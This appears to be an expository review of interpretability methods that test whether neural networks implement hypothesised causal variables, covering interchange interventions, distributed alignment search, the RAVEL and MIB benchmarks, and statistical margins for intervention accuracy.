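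They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable is the output, $o_5$. DAS found a nearly perfect match at the last position, as expected, since the network gives its answer there. It also found a direction at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

To understand the 0.78, Li and colleagues built the same kind of graph as in the 2021 experiments, linking two inputs if the swap works in both directions. A single failed swap can break up a large clique, so they looked for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked, as long as the density stays above 98%. The largest group becomes a "bucket", and the search can then continue on the remaining inputs.

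In the main bucket, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false, so the formula reduces to $o_5 = o_3$ and a direction that tracks only $o_3$ behaves exactly like the output. In the remaining inputs, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true.

If this explanation is right and the direction carries only $o_3$, then after a swap the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's $o_1 \wedge o_2$, while the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer. The two disagree only if the source's $o_3$ is false (probability 1/2) and the two inputs differ on $o_1 \wedge o_2$ (probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8). The expected IIA is therefore 1 − 3/16, or 81%, close to the observed 78%. An idle component would score 53%. So the direction seems to represent $o_3$ almost perfectly, and it would be wrong to read the 78% as the degree to which it represents the output.

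Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both buckets and a low one between them. The high score in the second bucket is less informative than it seems, because every input there has the answer "true", so no swap should change the output. The low score between buckets is the strongest evidence that the direction does not represent $o_1 \wedge o_2$.

The diagnosis suggests adding $o_4 = o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect match for $o_4$ at another position in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. Bucketing the inputs by the weaker match produced a group in which $o_1$ is always false, which led Li and colleagues to split $o_4$ into its two parts. They conclude that the network computes $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ rather than the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. The nearly perfect match for $o_4$ supports this, since the second formula has no such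 variable. Searching for $o_1 \vee o_3$ at the same positions would have compared the two formulas more directly.

Choosing the inputs on which a hypothesis works and then reporting that it works on them risks being circular. Li and colleagues address this by training a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to. In the logic task, a classifier given only the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ makes largely the same predictions as one given sparse autoencoder features, so the boundary between buckets is not just an accident of the sample.

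### Positions and languages

Li and colleagues applied the same method to a task that was not designed around a formula. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and must output the name of the person who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model looks up the answer by the position of the right statement in the list. Using 512 prompts, they swapped the whole residual stream at the last token of layer 15 between pairs of prompts. The swap produced the predicted output in both directions for only 24% of the pairs.

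The main bucket, which holds the successes, consists mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the failures are mostly about the six in between. Other researchers had already found this pattern by checking the positions one at a time. A simple rule that selects those four positions gives an IIA of 90% on new prompts. A classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features reaches 98%, so position in the list doesn't fully explain the successes. These scores test the hypothesis because many of the pairs within the bucket involve different positions, so the swap should change the answer.

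The third experiment is harder to interpret. It uses RAVEL, a benchmark about facts that a network stores together, to look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city but not its country or time zone. The trained subspace had an IIA of 14.3% on new examples, and about 10% of pairs were linked. Bucketing separated the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of around 98% within each language. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages without representing language in general. But swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no effect on the output would also succeed within each language and fail between languages.

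### Combining partial hypotheses

Pîslar and colleagues join hypotheses that hold on different inputs into a single high-level model, called a combined model. They divide the inputs into groups and assign a hypothesis to each group. For each input, only the variables of its group's hypothesis are active. Under one combined model, for instance, the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, and adds $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6. Inputs that fit no hypothesis are assigned to the trivial model.

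This allows a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but explains nothing, while assigning every input to one substantive hypothesis explains them all, but often wrongly. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs outside the trivial model the strength of the combined model. For each hypothesis, they build a group of inputs greedily, starting with those that succeed in the most swaps and continuing as long as the group's IIA stays above a set minimum. They assign the largest group to its hypothesis, then repeat the process on the remaining inputs.

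In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than any single hypothesis when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher. At 80%, the advantage disappeared. The second experiment used GPT-2 small fine-tuned on logical expressions with two truth values, $X$ and $Y$, joined by "and" or "or". A "not" may apply to any of $X$, $Y$ and the whole expression, which makes 64 possible inputs. With a minimum IIA of 100%, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs. A combination of "the component holds $X$" and "the component holds $X'$", where $X'$ is $X$ after any "not" applied to it, covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

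On the 32 inputs where $X$ is true, a swap gives $X$ the value it already had, so an idle component passes every test of the hypothesis that it holds $X$. Of the other 32, $X'$ is true on 16, and an idle component passes every swap among those under the hypothesis that it holds $X'$. Together these cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%, which is the same coverage the combined model achieved. The 88% is better evidence, because no combination of two hypotheses about idle components could cover more than 75% in this way. This doesn't show that the subspaces were idle, but coverage alone can't rule it out. The addition results are less vulnerable to this problem, since only a tenth of the inputs share any one value of $X$.

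Dividing the inputs into groups also removes some tests, because each group's score includes only the swaps within it. This excludes swaps between groups, which are often the ones that fail. A combined model with many small groups could score well because few difficult swaps remain.

### Margins of error

Most papers report an IIA as a single number. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of an average over some population of inputs and interventions, and asks researchers to state that population, because the choice can change the result a lot. In one experiment, Asiaee took a network that reads handwritten digits and reduced one of its layers from 512 neurons to the 256 whose activity varies most. The test swapped a random selection of those 256 neurons in both the original and the reduced network, then checked whether the two networks' outputs agreed. Each neuron's chance of being selected determined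 the population of interventions. The outputs agreed 99.0% of the time when that chance was 10%, but only 68.9% of the time when it was 50%.

Once the population is fixed, there is a standard margin of error. For $n$ independent swaps, with $n$ chosen in advance, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee fails if the researcher watches the score as it comes in and stops when it looks good, because a score that wanders will sooner or later wander somewhere favourable.

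Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for every possible sample size $n$. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point. The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all sample sizes, giving the $n$th a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. At 5,000 swaps the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 if the researcher had committed to 5,000 in advance.

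A second method usually gives much narrower intervals. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new result will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, $m$ can be rejected with 95% confidence. Wrong values of $m$ are rejected quickly when the results vary little. This method needed 64 swaps to show that the reduced digit network agrees with the original at least 90% of the time under the milder swaps, while the simple method needed 1,141. Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checks every ten swaps and stops as soon as the result is favourable. In 500 such runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

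Researchers also tend to look harder where they have already seen failures. A plain average of these tests would make the hypothesis look worse than it is on the stated population. Asiaee's method draws each intervention from a mixture, for example 70% from the original distribution and 30% from one that concentrates on suspected failures. It then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Because the original distribution always makes up 70% of the mixture in this example, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average under the original distribution, as long as the researcher chooses the mixture before seeing the next result.

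The guarantee does not make the search efficient. To show that a poor abstraction scores below 70%, a sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 swaps, compared with 88 for random sampling. To show that a borderline abstraction scores at least 90%, it needed 3,800, compared with 1,217. These medians come from five runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but learning from failures clearly did not reduce the number of swaps in general.

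In experiments like the earlier ones, researchers often search many locations and report the best, so the margin of error must account for the search. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted probability of error by the number of candidates, which widens the margin noticeably for dozens of locations. Swapping every pair among 1,000 examples also calls for a much wider margin than a million independent swaps would, because each example takes part in about 2,000 of the swaps. The addition experiment avoids this second problem because its graph covers all 1,000 possible inputs.

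Asiaee says that the method deals only with estimation. It can establish that an IIA is above 90% for a given alignment and population of swaps, but not whether a high IIA means that the alignment has captured the network's mechanism. Researchers can study that question on networks whose structure they know in advance.

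## Searching for concepts spread over many neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network stores one concept as the sum of their activations and another as the first activation minus the second. On a base input the activations are (3, 1), so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. On a source input they are (0, 2), so the sum is 2 and the difference is −2. A researcher wants to give the first concept its source value without changing the second. As with the tilted coordinates earlier, swapping a single neuron fails. Overwriting neuron 1 gives (0, 1) and overwriting neuron 2 gives (3, 2), and either swap changes both concepts. The activations with the source's sum and the base's difference are (2, 0), so the researcher has to change both neurons at once.

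This is easy when we know that the concepts are a sum and a difference. In a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance, and there are infinitely many to try. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the directions by gradient descent.

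### Rotate, swap, rotate back

DAS relies on the distributed interchange intervention, which multiplies the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then undoes the multiplication. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it turns or reflects the space without stretching it. In the example,

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

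turns the base (3, 1) into (2.83, 1.41) and the source (0, 2) into (1.41, −1.41). The new coordinates are the sum and the difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Giving the base the source's first coordinate produces (1.41, 1.41), and $R^{-1}$ turns this into (2, 0).

In a layer with $d$ activations, a concept may occupy a subspace of $k$ dimensions. Let $U$ be the $d \times k$ matrix whose columns are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations, the intervention is

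$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + U\,(U^\top h_s - U^\top h_b).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the source and the base along those $k$ directions, and $U$ adds it to the base activations. The part of the base activations at right angles to the subspace doesn't change.

Before training, the researcher chooses a high-level model, a variable $V$ in it, a layer, a token position and a size $k$. Training then repeats four steps:

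1. Draw a base $b$ and a source $s$, and use the high-level model to work out the output that should follow if $V$ took its source value. This counterfactual output is the label.
2. Run the network on both inputs and carry out the intervention with the current $R$.
3. Measure how much probability the network now gives to the label.
4. Adjust $R$ slightly so that the probability goes up.

In symbols, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

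$$-\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $p_R$ is the network's output distribution after the intervention. IIA itself can't serve as the loss, because a count of successes doesn't change smoothly with $R$.

Training changes only $R$. The high-level model stays fixed, and so do the network's weights, because training them could teach the network the algorithm instead of testing whether it was already there. Comparing layers, positions or subspace sizes requires a separate search for each.

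A search for a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space has $k(d-k)$ free parameters, or 32,704 for 8 dimensions out of 4,096. With only a few thousand training pairs, a high IIA on those pairs could reflect overfitting, so IIA should be measured on pairs held out of training.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Running a separate search for every possible $k$ is impractical for large layers, since a layer with 1,024 activations would need 1,024 searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which makes $k$ trainable. $R$ can put the useful directions anywhere in the list of rotated coordinates, including next to each other. If they form one block, the method can find $k$ by learning where the block begins and ends.

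With boundaries $a$ and $b$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The intervention now mixes the two runs, taking a share $m_i$ of each coordinate from the source and $1 - m_i$ from the base. The temperature $\beta$ controls how sharp the edges are. If the boundaries are 0 and 100 and $\beta$ is 10, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 27%. At $\beta = 1$ these shares are more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%. Training starts with soft edges, so that gradient descent can move the boundaries, and gradually lowers $\beta$. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1.

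### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained on hierarchical equality, the task that the hand-built network performed. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found two 8-dimensional subspaces, one for each pair's equality, with an IIA of 100%. Subspaces of one dimension each still gave 88%. The best alignment to blocks of adjacent neurons reached only 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one that keeps each variable in its own neurons gave 73%. By the third layer, DAS reached only 50%, the level of guessing, presumably because the network had already merged the two variables into its answer. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, although 640,000 pairs is a lot for fitting such a small rotation.

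A subspace that carried the objects themselves could pass the same test, because swapping both objects in a pair also swaps whether they are equal. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace for the left pair to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 51%, so the subspace seems to encode equality and not the objects.

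The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and adding "not" to both reverses the direction of entailment. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. In BERT's ninth layer, DAS aligned each variable with 256 of the 768 dimensions and again reached 100% IIA, compared with 51% for the neuron-aligned version. But the subspace for entailment between words split almost perfectly into smaller ones for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the subspace that seemed to represent entailment instead stored the two words, which later layers could compare.

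The 98% may be weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. According to the appendix, the sources for the second search combine the premise's word with a new word in the other sentence. If "the premise" here means the base's premise, the source already has the entailment relation that the swap should produce, so a subspace encoding only the relation would also pass the test.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

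Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca has to say "yes" if the amount falls within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time without special training for the task. Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models that each solve the task and searched for their variables in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the amount to the end of the prompt.

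| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The two comparison models scored much higher, both in absolute terms and relative to the random rotations. The two are compatible, since the first leaves the upper limit to the output step. A score can exceed Alpaca's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

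The low scores of the other two models are harder to interpret. Alpaca must have access to the range somewhere, if only at the tokens that state it, but those tokens come before the amount. Wu and colleagues searched only from the amount onwards and found no good match for the range there. One would expect this result if the network compares the amount with the limits at that point and doesn't use the range afterwards. However, the search covered only seven layers, so it could have missed the range.

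The best evidence comes from testing a learned subspace in new settings without retraining it. Wu and colleagues trained a subspace for the lower limit using the range from $5.49 to $8.49, and it scored 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The subspaces for the two comparisons scored 83% both when irrelevant text preceded the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". When the researchers searched a LLaMA network with random weights, some positions reached 69%, little better than always giving the most common answer, and the score fell to zero in the new settings. Learned subspaces can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the network's normal computation.

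### How Llama adds months

The Alpaca experiment compared hypotheses by their IIAs alone. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, needed more than IIAs to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that small transformers trained on modular addition compute with periodic functions. Llama might therefore move six steps around a circle of twelve months, directly from August to February. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 to February.

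Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the offset and the answer. If the base is "one month after July" and the source is "three months after January", swapping the starting month should give February, swapping the offset October, and swapping the answer April. They trained separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, each on 3,584 pairs of prompts that Llama answers correctly, and tested them on 512 others. The table gives the test IIAs at layer 18, with the two inputs measured just before the layer's MLP and the answer just after it.

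| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

A component that played no role would score only about 8% on months. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 16 subspace sizes and kept the one with the best test score, which inflates the figures slightly but can't account for much of them. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, so Llama evidently combines the inputs in this MLP. For plain addition, the two inputs are already harder to separate before the MLP.

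These results don't show whether Llama uses a circle or a sum, because in both accounts it combines a starting month with an offset. To decide between them, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks, using the answer subspaces of both tasks together. If Llama converts sums into months, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they did so about as often as Llama answers correctly without intervention.

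The reverse swap is more telling. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so if the subspace held only the position on a twelve-month circle, patching from either question into an addition prompt should have the same effect. Instead, Llama produced different numbers. It gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. That figure includes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit when the sums are always small.

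The two-step account also explains some of Llama's mistakes. Llama always names the right month when the sum is 12 or less, but does so only 55% of the time when the sum is larger and must be converted. When activations from questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", were patched into an addition prompt, the correct sum was recovered in 63% of interventions. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

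Feucht and colleagues also traced the sum to individual neurons. They selected the 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose output vectors overlap most with the answer subspace for addition. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a neuron with period 10 responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24. The neurons that matter for months are among the same 28, even though these periods suit decimal numbers and not a calendar.

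The evidence on weekdays is less clear, because patching gave a regular pattern only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues adopted that numbering after seeing the results and don't claim to understand why it fits. They also leave open how Llama converts the sum into a month and whether other models work the same way.

### Larger models

Running the search at many layers takes a lot of compute. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS on six models with up to 13 billion parameters, but considered a full search of the layers computationally infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion.

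Fixing the candidate directions in advance and learning only which of them to swap takes less computation. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They took the singular vectors of the model's activations, which are perpendicular directions given by a standard matrix decomposition, and trained a mask to select which ones to swap. They also swapped whole activation vectors for comparison.

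In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and Llama is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The hypothesis is that Llama first works out whether the correct drink is the first or the second in the story, and only then looks up which drink that is. In one pair of stories, the original mentions beer and then coffee, and the answer is coffee. The other story mentions tea first, and its answer is tea. If the last token's activations encode the drink itself, replacing them with those from the other story should change the answer from "coffee" to "tea". If they encode only the drink's place in the order, the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the original story.

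Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", and swaps after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 test cases. The trained subspaces and the whole vectors gave the same results. The "beer" result is strong evidence for a variable that represents order. If the test cases are a fair sample of such stories, 80 successes out of 80 would put the true success rate above about 95%.

### What the researcher has to supply

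Because DAS can't propose a variable, a researcher has to think of one, place it in a high-level model and work out what output each swap should produce. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes DAS as a supervised method, with these expected outputs as the labels. The labels are easy to produce for sums and months, where a short program can compute them. They are harder to produce for a concept like politeness, because people may disagree about the variable's value and no rule gives the exact words that should follow if it changed.

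If two hypotheses predict the same labels, a search trained on those labels can't distinguish between them. Trinley and colleagues studied sentences in which a technician goes by "they", a customer then goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It might use the pronoun bound to the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the one that fits a stereotype of technicians. DAS found a subspace for each of these mechanisms in all six models, with IIAs between 60% and 100% at the best layer. Trinley and colleagues then tested the frozen subspaces on three sets of pairs. In each set, two of the mechanisms agree on the source's pronoun and the third differs. The subspace for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the others, but those for binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together. The three searches may therefore have found only two distinct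 representations.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using pairs built so that changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. On held-out problems, the best subspaces produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. A component with no effect would score zero, so the second subspace had some effect, but neither is a convincing carry variable. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it at a layer or position that the search didn't cover, or in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues likewise caution that failing to find a structure with Boundless DAS doesn't prove that it is missing.

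## Whether neurons, dictionary features and learned subspaces isolate a concept

DAS needs labelled examples and a new search for every concept. Researchers could avoid most of that work if single neurons, or the features of an autoencoder trained once, already matched concepts one to one. They can check this with interchange interventions, because the same kind of swap works on a neuron, a dictionary feature or a subspace.

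### Machine-written labels for neurons

In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to guess the neuron's activity on ten passages, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested whether their descriptions were true.

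The first test checks whether a neuron is active on everything its label describes and on nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on days that did not follow the word "on", and was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed it. Another, labelled "small or minor changes", was about as active on "drastic" and "major" as on words that fitted its label.

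Labels like these can get high scores because ten passages rarely reveal their mistakes. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the label will almost certainly look perfect. Many labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it's unclear whether spaghetti counts as related.

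The second test is an interchange intervention. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues wrote two such tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, locations and verbs. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped the values of groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels fitted the concept and had the highest scores. On most tasks, except those about numbers, these groups did no better than equally large groups of random neurons.

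Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all the layer's neurons. Ranking by correlation had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs, but the result shows that some groups of neurons do have the expected effect and that GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify them.

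Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. The test counts only swaps that produce a new answer, so a neuron that contributes a little alongside hundreds of others would fail it. The result is evidence against each concept having its own neuron, but not against neurons having smaller roles. A newer model than GPT-4 might write more accurate labels for neurons, but better labels wouldn't increase a single neuron's effect on the answer.

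### One fact about a city at a time

The year task tests whether a swap transfers a concept, but not whether it transfers anything else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures both. It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with several attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

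Take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, and suppose that a researcher claims to have found the component for "continent". After a swap, the network should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". For a target attribute $A$,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \text{share of swaps after which } A \text{ takes the source's value},$$

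$$\text{Iso}(A) = \text{average share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value},$$

and the combined score is the average of the two. With only three attributes, four possible components would score as follows.

| What the component carries | Continent | Country | Language | Cause | Isolation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent only | Asia | France | French | 100% | 100% | 100% |
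| Continent and country | Asia | Japan | French | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Everything about the city | Asia | Japan | Japanese | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Nothing | Europe | France | French | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A component can therefore get a combined score of 50% without isolating a concept, either by carrying every attribute or by having no effect. In practice, a component with no effect would score slightly differently, because the network sometimes answers wrongly even without a swap and some pairs of cities share an attribute.

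The isolation score also assumes that the attributes are separate inside the network. A city's country determines its continent. If the network worked out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, and RAVEL would penalise a component that represents the country perfectly. The format of the answers causes a similar problem. Time zones usually begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the continent can easily change the time-zone answer.

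### Training for both scores

Ordinary DAS trains a subspace only to change the target attribute, so it has no reason to avoid directions that carry other attributes. In Llama-2-7B, the subspace that DAS found for a city's continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*),$$

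where $n$ is the number of other attributes. Both kinds of term are cross-entropy losses of the sort that DAS already uses. For the continent, the left-hand term rewards "Asia" and the terms in the sum reward "France", "French" and so on. The same subspace has to satisfy all of them.

On cities held out of training, this raised the average isolation score from 51% to 90% but lowered the cause score from 73% to 57%. Swapping the better-isolated subspaces therefore failed to change the target 43% of the time.

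Country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. Five methods trained with different objectives all had trouble with both pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the network or the data rather than in any one method. The data alone may explain the trouble with country and language, because the two usually change together. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related across cities, so their trouble needs another explanation. Both are measured in degrees, and the network may therefore handle them similarly.

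The two goals conflict for verbs. If the base is "walk" and the source is "jump", swapping in the source's past tense should turn "walked" into "jumped" but leave "walks" alone. The obvious way to produce "jumped" is to change which verb the network represents, but this also changes "walks". On unseen verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense in 92% of swaps but kept the other attributes only 12% of the time. Multi-task DAS changed the past tense in only 1% of swaps and kept the other attributes 88% of the time, so it had in effect learned to do nothing.

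### What the RAVEL scores hide

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama-2-7B, always swapping values in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Their "neurons" are the 4,096 entries of the residual stream, not the neurons inside an MLP. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The table gives results for entities held out of training. It omits the swap of the whole vector, which scored 40.5% over all five kinds of entity.

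| Component | Basis for choosing it | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation | Cities: combined | All entities: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Attribute classifier | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Dictionary features | Attribute classifier | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% | 48.6% |
| Subspace from a probe | Attribute labels | 46.2% | 51.6% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Neurons | Swaps | 61.0% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
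| Neurons, multi-task | Swaps, both scores | 59.9% | 63.8% | 61.8% | 53.7% |
| DAS subspace | Swaps | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% | 56.5% |
| DAS subspace, multi-task | Swaps, both scores | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% | 60.1% |

Principal components scored lower than a component with no effect would. The dictionary features averaged about 50%. For language, swapping them changed the target attribute in only 5% of cases and preserved the other attributes in 92%, so they had almost no effect. For country, swapping them changed the target in 70% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 40%. The features did not half-isolate either concept, although the average could suggest that they did.

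DAS is trained using the concept under test, but this explains only part of its success. Training on swaps seems to help more. The probe was also trained with the attribute labels, to find a subspace from which a classifier could read the attribute, but not on the results of swaps. It scored 48.8%, about the same as the dictionary features. DAS, which learns its subspace by training on swaps, scored 7.7 points higher.

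A method also does better when it can choose directions rather than only individual neurons. Neurons selected through swaps scored 4.3 points lower than DAS, which used the same training signal. When both methods used multi-task training, the gap was 6.4 points for unseen entities and 11.7 for unseen prompts.

The dictionary features had several handicaps in this comparison. Huang and colleagues trained a fairly small autoencoder, with 16,384 features, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity. They selected its features with a classifier but selected neurons using swaps. An autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing an activation through it can change the model's answer even when no feature has been changed. The other methods in the table use rotations or the original coordinates, which lose no information.

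### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed some of these handicaps in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has one track for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task and another for finding causal variables. In the causal-variable track, they used publicly available autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected neurons, principal components and dictionary features in the same way, by training a mask for each task that switches each candidate on or off to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. DAS learned its directions from the same kind of training signal.

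One task is answering multiple-choice questions, where the high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the base has choices A to D with the right answer last, and the source has choices Q to T with the right answer second. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce "B", the second letter in the base, while replacing the base's letter with the source's should produce "R". Another task is two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.

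*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for these tasks and for a part of RAVEL that is also in the track. The table gives the IIA at each method's best layer, in Llama unless stated otherwise.

| Component | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry | Carry (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 83% | 64% | 70% | 91% | 65% | 35% |
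| Neurons | 80% | 59% | 64% | 73% | 58% | 43% |
| Principal components | 74% | 54% | 57% | 74% | 56% | 44% |
| Dictionary features | 72% | 57% | 57% | 65% | 55% | 44% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 53% | 57% | 68% | 45% | 35% |

The table omits the retrieved answer because results on it don't distinguish the methods. All of them, including swapping the whole vector, reach 99% or 100% on it in Llama.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that dictionary features are no better than neurons. The table broadly supports both claims. For the answer position, dictionary features did slightly worse than swapping everything. The comparison with neurons is more damaging for autoencoders, because the selection method was the same and because these "neurons" are again entries of the residual stream, whose axes have no special status and should be worse than the directions an autoencoder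 is supposed to find.

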